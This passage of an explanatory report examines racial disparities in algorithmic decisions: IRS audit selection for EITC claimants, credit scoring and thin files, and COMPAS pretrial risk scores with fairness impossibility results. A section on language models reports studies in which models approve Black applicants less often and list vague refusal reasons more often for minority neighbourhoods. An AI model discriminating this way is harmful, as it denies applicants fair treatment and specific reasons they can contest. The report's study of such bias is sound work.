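The IRS could rank returns by the chance of an error or by the money it expects to find. Suppose return A has a 60 per cent chance of a $3,000 error and return B has a 30 per cent chance of a $10,000 error. To find as many errors as possible, the IRS should audit A first, but to find as much money as possible it should start with B, because the expected amounts are $1,800 for A and $3,000 for B.

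The IRS had a reason to prefer returns like A. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines federal agencies for Congress, and its *Tax Enforcement* explains that the IRS judged the Dependent Database mainly by its "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no additional revenue. Audits of returns like A would have a no-change rate of 40 per cent, against 70 per cent for returns like B, so auditing returns like A would look more successful even though it brought in less revenue on average.

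The agency also has to decide which money to count. Suppose the possible error on return A is a wrongly claimed child, so the whole $3,000 is overclaimed credit. On return B, the possible error is hidden business income, and only $2,000 of the $10,000 is overclaimed credit, with the rest unpaid tax on that income. The expected overclaimed credit is $1,800 for A and $600 for B, so a program that counts only overclaimed credits ranks A first again, even though it now counts dollars. The choice of which money to count mattered much more for the racial gap than the choice between predicting the chance of a credit error and predicting its size. Elzayn and colleagues found no sign that the second choice was driving the gap.

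The researchers tested the IRS's choice of goal by simulating audits of EITC claimants in the random sample, keeping the overall audit rate at its actual level of 1.45 per cent. Some simulations ranked returns by overclaimed refundable credits (the EITC and two others), and others by all underreported tax, which includes those credits. For each goal, the researchers ranked returns by a model's predictions and then by the true amounts, which the IRS could not know in advance.

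| Basis for ranking returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The model that predicted credit overclaims produced audit rates close to the real ones of 3.00 and 1.04 per cent, which suggests that the IRS was pursuing much the same goal. The government's description of the Dependent Database as a way to find people who do not qualify for refundable credits also suggests this. In this respect, the database is more like a benefit-fraud model than a general search for tax evasion.

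The goal matters because Black and non-Black claimants tend to make different errors. By the probabilistic estimate, about 27 per cent of Black claimants and 16 per cent of others wrongly claimed a dependant. Some people with substantial business income hide so much of it that they appear poor enough for the EITC, and those who hide the most are disproportionately non-Black. They are a low priority when auditors look for overclaimed credits, because the credit is capped but the tax on hidden income is not.

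Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the credit's rules partly explain why these errors differ by race, though they did not investigate the cause. A man who lives with his partner and helps support her child generally cannot claim that child unless the couple are married. The rule applies to everyone, but it may affect Black Americans more often because they are less likely to marry.

The goal explains only part of the gap. Ranking by true credit overclaims would produce a gap of 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.96 in the real audits. Some of the difference probably comes from prediction errors. The Dependent Database uses birth records to check whether a child belongs to the person claiming them, and the records of children claimed by Black taxpayers are more likely to lack information about the father, so an eligible father may look suspicious because a government record is incomplete.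 This could help explain the high audit rates of unmarried Black men with dependants, though the researchers describe their evidence on prediction errors as suggestive.

A search for all underreported tax would not produce equal audit rates either. Under the predictive model, non-Black claimants would be audited at nearly four times the rate of Black claimants. With perfect information, the ratio would be about 2.2, so this model seems to exaggerate a real difference in the opposite direction. IRS officials say that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, and neither model fully meets that standard.

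### Cost, staffing and the law

The IRS has often defended its audits of EITC claimants by citing cost. In ProPublica's 2019 *IRS Now Audits Poor Americans at About the Same Rate*, a spokesman called audits by letter "the most efficient use of IRS' limited examination resources". Lower-level employees could conduct them from a central office, and the agency had lost many of the skilled auditors it needed to examine wealthy taxpayers. ProPublica later reported that when a senator asked for a plan to correct the imbalance, the IRS replied that it would not have one until Congress restored its funding.

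The simulations partly support this defence. Switching from predicted credit overclaims to predicted total underreporting would raise the share of audited returns with substantial business income from 3 to 93 per cent. At the average costs given earlier, an audit would then cost about $345 instead of $33. It would also uncover about $4,200 more in underreported tax, so the IRS would recover the extra cost many times over even if it collected only part of that money. But the cheaper audits would still find more underreported tax per dollar spent. An agency with a fixed budget and few experienced auditors therefore has a reason to prefer them, and Elzayn and colleagues accept that the IRS might have to audit fewer EITC returns at first.

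Cost does not fully justify the racial gap, however. When the researchers held fixed the share of audits that went to returns with substantial business income, ranking by total underreporting selected more Black taxpayers than it did without that limit, but still fewer than the real audits did. The IRS might also make business audits cheaper by conducting more of them by letter.

Federal law also requires the IRS to measure improper payments, meaning money that the government pays out in error. This requirement in effect sets a minimum number of random research audits of EITC returns. The law does not fix the number of ordinary audits, and according to Elzayn and colleagues, Congress does not compel the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other underreporting.

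Political pressure has probably mattered more than the law. The high audit rate for EITC claimants dates from a 1997 deal between House Republicans and the Clinton administration that preserved the credit's funding in return for stricter enforcement. A Treasury Department advisory group's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) concludes that outside demands to crack down on overpayments influenced how IRS staff set up audit algorithms.

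The way the IRS measured audit success may have reinforced the pattern. GAO found that under the no-change rate, an audit counted as successful when the taxpayer failed to reply, because the IRS then disallowed the claim. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond to its letters. But a taxpayer who misses a letter after moving, or doesn't understand which documents to send, may still be entitled to the credit. Since the IRS uses past results to plan future audits, counting these non-replies as successes could create a feedback loop that selects the kinds of returns whose filers don't answer.

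### Has the gap closed?

In May 2023, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial research supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face a disproportionate number of audits. He also promised that the IRS would use estimated race only to study past audits, never to choose whom to audit. By September, the IRS (2023) had confirmed the study's general findings through its own work. It committed to sending far fewer audit letters about the EITC and certain other credits, and it had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. It also announced two pilot projects and said it would publish the results.

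*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found that the responsible division began 86,521 EITC audits that year, down 53 per cent from 183,607 the year before. The division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107. Nearly all the audits it planned for 2024 still concerned people with incomes below $400,000, and the racial pattern of the additional audits is unclear.

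Auditing fewer people does not necessarily make selection fairer. If the IRS halved its audits of EITC claimants without changing how it chose them, the audit rate would fall from 3.00 to 1.50 per cent for Black claimants and from 1.04 to 0.52 per cent for other claimants. The gap in percentage points would also halve, but Black claimants would still be audited at almost three times the rate of other claimants.

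The changes to selection are therefore a better test. A new scoring model largely replaced the old one in 2024. Of two pilots, one uses machine learning to check eligibility for credits, and the other looks for questionable business expenses, partly to test the strategy that Elzayn and colleagues proposed. When TIGTA reported in May 2025, neither pilot had produced results. The IRS had done a preliminary analysis of racial disparities under the new scoring model but considered it too early to publish findings. It had also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing parental records. This helped considerably with mothers' details, but many fathers' details were still missing, more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for White ones.

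TIGTA also found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The agency agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year, but it can only estimate taxpayers' race because its records omit it. This omission keeps the selection program from using race directly, but it also makes other forms of racial bias harder to detect. Asking taxpayers directly might not solve the problem. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, told Bloomberg Government (*IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts*, 2024) that response rates had plummeted at some agencies that made the question voluntary.

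Political support for the work weakened in January 2025, when the Trump administration put the staff of the Treasury's Equity Hub on leave as part of its campaign against diversity programmes. According to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025), the president's order against such programmes probably stalled efforts to fix the audit gap. The IRS also lost many employees. It opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) linked a fall in audit revenue to the same cuts.

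None of these figures gives audit rates by race, so it is still unclear whether the gap has closed. Black taxpayers may well receive fewer audit letters than they did in 2014, because the IRS sends fewer to EITC claimants. But the loss of staff could push the agency back towards the cheap audits that produced most of the gap, as the loss of skilled auditors appears to have done before 2019.

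## Credit scores that say less about people with short credit histories

Credit scores have a better target variable than the hospital score or the tax audit program. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, and scores predict something very close to that, usually the chance of falling at least 90 days behind on a debt. But credit records contain less evidence about some people than about others, so lenders refuse some applicants who would have repaid.

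A credit bureau is a company that collects lenders' reports about borrowers. Its file on a person lists their loans and cards, the age of each, the amount owed and any missed payments. It also lists unpaid bills sent to debt collectors, some court records and recent applications for credit. A scoring formula turns the file into a number without using race or income. Most American adults have a file, and the Minneapolis Fed notes a claim that one common score, VantageScore 4.0, covers 94 per cent of them. But many files are thin, meaning they cover few accounts or few years. Young adults often have thin files, as do immigrants whose borrowing abroad doesn't appear in US bureaus' records, and people who use payday lenders that don't report to the main bureaus.

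Past exclusion from lending also produces thin files. Someone who cannot get a loan cannot build a record of repaying one, so the next lender sees the same thin file and may refuse too. This is a feedback loop of the kind described earlier, and Blattner and Nelson (2021) call it "credit score hysteresis" in *How Costly is Noise?*. In their data on US mortgage applicants, about 43 per cent of minority applicants had thin files, compared with 30 per cent of others. So did 69 per cent of applicants in the lowest quarter by income, about twice the share among everyone else.

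### Why a lender may refuse a good applicant

A lender that knows a signal is unreliable has a reason to discount it. It can do so by combining the applicant's own signal with the average for the group the applicant belongs to:

estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w depends on how informative the signal is. If V is the variance of true creditworthiness in the group and N is the variance of the noise in the signal, then w = V / (V + N). So w is 0.8 when N is a quarter of V and falls to 0.5 when N equals V.

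Suppose the group average is 650, the lender approves anyone it rates at 680 or above, and two applicants each have a signal of 700. The first has a long file and a w of 0.8, so the lender rates her at 0.8 × 700 + 0.2 × 650, or 690, and approves her. The second has a thin file and a w of 0.5, so the lender rates him at 675 and refuses him. He would have needed a signal of 710 to be approved, while she needed only 687.5.

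The lender's estimates can be right on average for both kinds of applicant and still disadvantage reliable people with thin files, who cannot distinguish themselves from the rest. Unreliable people with thin files benefit, since a signal of 600 becomes an estimate of 625 instead of the 610 it would produce with a long file. But when the cut-off is above the average, the extra noise in thin files reduces approvals for that group overall. If the two groups are equally creditworthy, with a standard deviation of 50 points in each, the lender approves about 25 per cent of applicants with long files and 20 per cent of those with thin ones.

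US law forbids lenders to use a racial average, but the group in the formula need not be racial. A scoring model in effect treats people with the same file as a group when it gives them all the same score. Two people might each have opened their only credit card a year ago and paid it on time, but one has also paid her rent promptly for ten years, while the other is often late with his. If their files leave out rent, no model can tell them apart, because the inputs for both are identical.

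### Noisy data or a faulty model

Blattner and Nelson used credit files for 50 million anonymised people, linked to property records and marketing data. They estimated minority status from names and addresses, much as Elzayn and colleagues did for taxpayers. Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so they checked whether applicants fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. This substitute is imperfect, because among people who got a mortgage, only 42 per cent of those in serious arrears on other debts were also behind on the mortgage, compared with about 4 per cent of the rest.

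They measured a score's accuracy by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter. Random guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect score would achieve 1. VantageScore 3.0, the score they studied, achieved 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. The gap by income was larger, with 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for lower-income applicants.

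The scoring model was one possible cause of the accuracy gap. A single formula may fit minority borrowers badly because it cannot use race, or because the majority dominates the training data. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, first on everyone together, then separately for each group, and then with the groups weighted equally. With their most accurate method, which combines many decision trees, the gap in accuracy between minority and other applicants was 0.047, 0.048 and 0.046 respectively. This method was about 0.05 more accurate than a simple statistical formula for both groups, so switching to it also barely changed the gap.

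Differences in credit records explained much more of the gap in accuracy. Scores predict less well for people who have few accounts, past defaults or no mortgage on file, and minority and low-income applicants are more likely to have such records. These differences accounted for 46 per cent of the gap for minority applicants and 53 per cent for low-income applicants. Most of the rest arose among people with no recorded default, perhaps because unstable incomes make a first default harder to predict. If so, part of the gap would remain even if payment records were complete.

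Blattner and Nelson then simulated a competitive mortgage market in which lenders use a version of the formula above to weigh noisy signals. They estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that in other applicants' scores. Giving both groups equally precise scores raised the approval rate for minority applicants from 37.4 to 45.4 per cent. The rate for other applicants was 54.5 per cent, so the gap fell from 17.1 to 9.1 percentage points. Nearly half of the gain came from approving more of the applicants who met the lenders' standard.

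The gap in approvals for low-income applicants fell only from 17.8 to 17.0 points. More precise scores also exposed risky borrowers whom lenders had been approving by mistake. The paper's headline claim that equal precision would halve the gap therefore holds for minority applicants but not for low-income applicants.

These decisions showed little sign of prejudice. If lenders had held minority applicants to a stricter standard, minority borrowers who only just qualified should have defaulted less often than others who only just qualified. The estimated default rates were 6.9 per cent for the minority borrowers and 6.3 per cent for the others, although both figures are imprecise.

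Other evidence suggests that missing information does not explain most of the gap in scores. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. Among those aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 per cent of Black people fell seriously behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47 per cent of White people, so more accurate scores could widen the average gap. Differences in income explained only about 30 per cent of the racial gap in repayment, and where people grew up had a large effect. Bakker and colleagues also suggest that thin files may partly result from missed payments in early adulthood.

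But the same data support part of Blattner and Nelson's account. Among people who didn't fall behind on any payments in the next four years, Black people had scores 71 points lower than White people. Even among those with no late payment between 1997 and 2020, the gap was about 13 points. Better information could separate reliable people from risky ones whose files look alike, which could help many Black borrowers get a loan even if it lowered their average score.

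### Where automation helps

More powerful models can make better use of the records lenders already have, but they cannot fill in missing ones. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2020), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared a conventional statistical model with a machine-learning model on 9.4 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. The machine-learning model predicted default better and spread its predictions more widely, so it rated some borrowers as safer than the conventional model did and others as riskier. In a later summary, Fuster and colleagues wrote that about 65 per cent of White and Asian borrowers gained from the change, but only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers did.

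They then calculated which applicants competing lenders would approve under each model and what interest rates the lenders would charge. The table gives these rates in percentage points above or below the market average.

| Borrowers | Approved, conventional model | Approved, machine learning | Rate, conventional model | Rate, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
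| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |

Machine learning raised approvals for every group, most of all for Black borrowers, because it identified acceptable risks among people the older model would have rejected. But it also widened the gap in interest rates between Black and White borrowers from about 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points. The newer model was better at inferring race from the other data, but this wasn't the main reason it was more accurate, since adding race to the older model produced less than 8 per cent of the total improvement. Lenders had already approved every loan in the data, so the approval figures are less certain for the kinds of applicants they usually refuse.

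Studies of actual lending also suggest that automation improves borrowers' access to loans more than it improves the price they pay. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) examined loans guaranteed by the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The guarantee fee depends on the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the home's value. As NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* explains, the guarantee protects lenders against default, so differences in rates between borrowers who match on both measures reflect the lender's pricing and not its credit risk.

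Black and Latino borrowers paid over $450 million a year more than equally risky White borrowers on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans and loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Online lenders had gaps similar to those of traditional lenders on the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, and smaller ones on some FHA loans. Bartlett and colleagues' 2019 working paper had also found no discrimination by online lenders in approvals. A lender can use an algorithm to charge more to people who are unlikely to compare offers, even though the algorithm itself has no prejudice against them.

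*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* likewise associates automated underwriting with smaller racial gaps in access and slightly larger ones in cost, though it puts the overall cost gap near zero. Automation may also have little prejudice left to remove from approvals. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* attributes most of the racial gap in refusals to observable risk factors and leaves only one or two percentage points unexplained, part of which reflects risks the researchers could not observe directly. But those risk factors include credit scores, so a lender that treats everyone with the same score identically will still pass on any disadvantage the score contains.

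### Language models and alternative data

Language models can introduce direct discrimination into a process that was supposed to ignore race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tested models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI on real mortgage applications, varying the credit score and the applicant's stated race. In results updated in 2025, Black applicants needed scores about 52 points higher than White applicants to be approved equally often. Names and cities that hinted at race also produced gaps. Telling the models to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the gap in recommended interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

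Such instructions don't always work. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real applications. The versions differed only in the neighbourhood's minority share and, slightly, in its relative income. Three of the models refused applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model refused 54.7 per cent of applications, compared with 34.0 per cent when the same applicants were placed in a mostly White neighbourhood. Telling this model to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. For another model, a general instruction to be fair increased the gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

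The fourth model had almost no gap in refusals, but its output listed more reasons when it refused applicants from minority neighbourhoods. In the New York comparison, 51.3 per cent of those refusals included the uninformative category "Other", against 7.7 per cent when the same applicants were given a White neighbourhood. US rules require lenders to give specific reasons, partly because an applicant cannot correct or dispute a vague one.

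Missing information may have enlarged these gaps. The applications contained no credit score or employment history, so the models had little to use except a few financial figures and the neighbourhood, much like a lender with a low w who relies on the group average. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not test the larger models that lenders are more likely to use. Still, neither experiment gives a reason to expect that a language model would help people with thin files, because it would have the same limited information about them.

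Alternative data, meaning payment records from outside the usual credit file, could help more directly. Rent is one example, since a tenant can pay it for ten years without adding a line to a credit file. If a rent record raised w from 0.5 to 0.8 for the applicant with a signal of 700, and left the signal unchanged, he would get the loan. A tenant who often paid late might do worse than before, so the effect on the gap between groups depends on what the new records contain as well as how many people they cover.

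Tests of adding other data have been discouraging. When Blattner and Nelson added payday loan records to their models, the gap in accuracy did not shrink. Bakker and colleagues cite research finding that more account information would widen the gap in scores between Black and White people. They also cite work in which broader reporting increased access to credit overall but left large racial gaps.

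Blattner suggested to Stanford GSB that lenders could also gather the missing evidence by approving some people with relatively low scores and seeing who repays, as some online lenders already do. This would break the feedback loop, but lenders would face more defaults, and borrowers who failed to repay would end up with worse credit records.

### US lending rules since July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The regulation that implements it also recognised disparate impact, but in April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule that removed all references to disparate impact from 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). According to KPMG (2026), the bureau reasoned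 that the statute's phrase "on the basis of" does not refer to the effects of an action.

Disparate impact was the natural ground for challenging a noisy credit score, as it was for the hospital score. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading, which is part of a wider dispute over discrimination without intent. Mortgage applicants may instead be able to sue under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015. The Act does not cover ordinary credit cards or car loans, which many people use to start building a credit file.

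The new rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer loans designed for groups they have underserved. NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the rule, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that it practically eliminates such programmes at for-profit lenders. The programmes were one of the few ways a bank could deliberately lend to people with little credit history and give them a chance to build a repayment record.

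## Pretrial risk scores and the conflict between definitions of fairness

Many US courts use risk scores to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Like credit scores, these scores estimate how likely someone is to do something in the future. But courts have poorer data on outcomes than lenders, because they see arrests rather than offences. They also face a dispute about fairness that better data might not settle. In 2016 a news organisation and a software company examined the same score and the same defendants but reached opposite conclusions about racial bias, because they defined fairness differently. Researchers then proved that almost no score can satisfy both definitions.

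### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk assessment tool developed by Northpointe. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending (recidivism), violence and missing a court date. It labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial, while other places also use them in sentencing and parole.

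According to Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the questionnaire asks about earlier arrests, crime among friends and family, employment, housing, drug use and personality. It does not ask about race, but past discrimination can affect several of these factors, so they could carry systemic bias into the score. Outsiders cannot easily check how much each answer counts because the formula is secret. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* inferred parts of the formula from public data, disputed some of ProPublica's claims about what it contains and suggested that COMPAS scores may often be miscalculated.

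ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but leaves out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. It groups medium and high scores together as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, both attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do. The table shows the results, and some of its percentages are calculated from ProPublica's counts.

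| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest, among those labelled low risk | 35% | 29% |

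ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two error rates in the middle of the table. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher-risk label. Among those with a new arrest, White defendants were much more likely to have a low-risk label. When only high scores counted as risky, the first disparity grew to about three to one.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias, pointing out that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups: a new arrest followed in 63 and 59 per cent of cases. Other critics tested calibration, which compares the groups at each score instead of on either side of one threshold, and found that COMPAS passed. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) confirmed that it was approximately calibrated by race.

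If anything, the small departures from calibration favoured Black defendants. Among people labelled low risk, 35 per cent of Black defendants and 29 per cent of White defendants had a new arrest. A judge who relied on the label alone would slightly underestimate the recorded risk of the Black defendants.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year limit incorrectly and kept too many people with new arrests in its data. This inflated the base rates and the figures in the last two rows of the table. It had little effect on the two error rates, because each is calculated only among people who had the same outcome.

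### Three definitions of fairness

The dispute involved two definitions of fairness, and a third often appears alongside them:

- Calibration, which the hospital score achieved for cost but not for illness, here means equal rates of new arrests at each score.
- Equal false positive rates require that, among people with no new arrest, the score flags the same share of every group.
- Equal selection rates, also called statistical parity, require that the score flags the same share of every group overall.

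Calibration matters to a judge who wants to know how much risk a score implies, while a defendant who would not be rearrested cares about the false positive rate, which is the chance of being labeled higher-risk anyway. Chouldechova shows how that label can become a penalty. If every higher-risk label added 30 days in jail, the gap of about 21 percentage points in Broward's false positive rates would mean that, among people with no new arrest, Black defendants spent an average of 6.4 more days in jail than White defendants.

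Differences in criminal history do not fully explain that gap. Chouldechova compared defendants with no new arrest, adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. The odds of a higher-risk label were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants, down from 2.6 times without the adjustment.

Fewer people defend equal selection rates in this setting. If the groups differ in how often they reoffend, even a program that predicted reoffending perfectly would flag a different share of each group. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit hiring or admissions better than predictions of crime.

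### Why the definitions conflict

Calibration and equal error rates conflict because of the base rates. To see why, take a group of N people and define four quantities:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group with a new arrest.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score flags.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest.
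- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without a new arrest whom the score flags.

The score correctly flags N × p × TPR people. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so there are N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags. Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people without a new arrest gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose each group has 100 people, with a PPV and TPR of 0.6.

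| | Group with a 50% base rate | Group with a 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 50 | 30 |
| Correctly flagged | 30 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 12 |
| People without a new arrest | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The same share of flagged people are arrested again in both groups, and the score flags the same share of those who are arrested again. Yet among people with no new arrest, those in the first group are more than twice as likely to have been flagged, because that group has more wrong flags and fewer people without a new arrest.

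The same arithmetic explains most of the gap in Broward. Combining the White defendants' PPV and TPR with the Black defendants' base rate gives a false positive rate of 38 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for White defendants. The rest of the gap arose because the labels correctly identified a larger share of the Black defendants who had a new arrest than of the White defendants who did.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, which does not depend on a threshold. They showed that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. First, the score must be calibrated in each group, so that 30 per cent of the people who score 0.3 have a new arrest. Second, the average score of people with a new arrest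 must be the same in both groups. Third, the average score of people without a new arrest must also be the same in both groups.

In the proof, let x be the average score of people with a new arrest and y the average score of people without one. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). If x and y are the same in two groups with different values of p, this equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which means the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

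A court therefore has to decide which equality to give up. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates in Broward, while keeping labels equally reliable, would require labelling about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who were later rearrested as low risk. A court could instead equalise both error rates by using a different threshold for each race, but two defendants with the same score could then receive different labels because of their race, which is direct discrimination.

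### When the records create the difference

The base rates in the identity are rates of arrest, which can differ between groups that reoffend equally often. Suppose that 40 per cent of the people in each of two groups reoffend, once each, and that 75 per cent of the offences in the first group and 50 per cent in the second lead to arrest. The recorded base rates are then 30 and 20 per cent. If PPV and TPR are again both 0.6, measured against arrests, the false positive rates are 17 and 10 per cent. Because the groups reoffend at the same rate, this gap comes entirely from the difference in how often their offences lead to arrest.

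Even a score that predicted arrests perfectly would not remove the problem. It would flag 30 of every 100 people in the first group and 20 of every 100 in the second, and because it made no errors in predicting arrests, it would meet all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. But it would flag three-quarters of the people who reoffended in the first group and only half of those in the second. Like the hospital score, it would pass an audit that used the variable it was built to predict, in this case arrests.

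Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so some defendants without a new arrest probably did reoffend. If police are more likely to catch offenders in one group, fairness tests based on arrests may give misleading results.

It is hard to tell whether arrest records overstate or understate offending in Black neighbourhoods. Heavier patrols can produce more arrests there for the same behaviour. But lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) point out that violence in segregated Black neighbourhoods has also often gone unpunished, which would make the records understate it. The direction of the error may therefore differ between drug offences and assaults, and a single score for "recidivism" combines the two.

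### Are these definitions requirements of fairness?

Hedden concludes from the theorems that perhaps fairness is still possible and most of the statistical criteria are not requirements of it. The argument uses an imaginary case in which everyone receives a coin at random and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. To predict how each person's coin will land, a program uses the label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The program treats nobody unfairly on the basis of their room.

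Room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, each room has 10 heads and 10 tails, so even the base rates are equal. But the program wrongly predicts heads for 3 of the 10 people whose coins land tails in room A and 4 of the 10 in room B. It also misses 1 of the 10 heads in room A and 4 of the 10 in room B.

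Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, and the program violates all of them except calibration. If the program is perfectly fair, none of the other ten can be necessary for fairness. The program's error rates differ between the rooms because the coins in room B are harder to predict. Error rates depend on how many people are close to the threshold as well as on how the program treats them. Corbett-Davies and Goel had raised this problem in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

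Hedden acknowledges that the argument has limits. It concerns predictions, not the decisions people base on them. Unequal error rates may still be evidence of a problem, such as the use of a proxy for race. And if a fair prediction leads to an unjust result, the remedy may be to change how courts use the prediction or the social conditions behind it.

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that the example leaves out what makes risk scores troubling. Each coin's label describes that coin alone, but a court can't release a defendant repeatedly to measure the risk of arrest, so it has to rely on what similar people did. Viganò and colleagues argue that this conflicts with a person's claim to be treated as an individual, so such predictions may need to meet further conditions, possibly including equal error rates.

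Hedden partly anticipates this reply with a second example, in which the program predicts a behaviour such as reoffending from any set of features. If people are assigned to the two rooms at random, the error rates can still differ, though no one seems to suffer because of their room. But race, unlike a randomly assigned room, influences both the facts that go into a score and the outcomes it predicts, as Hedden accepts. The examples show that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness, but they cannot show that COMPAS is fair.

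Calibration is the one criterion that survives Hedden's test, but Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the common defence that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu argues that each person belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated in all of them. In Broward County, for example, 47.5 per cent of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of the men. A judge who knows that the score is calibrated by race still doesn't know how to read a Black woman's high score. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

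Other philosophers doubt that fairness always requires calibration. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) argues that miscalibration between groups is unfair only in some settings. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen observes that people do not usually regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be judged differently.

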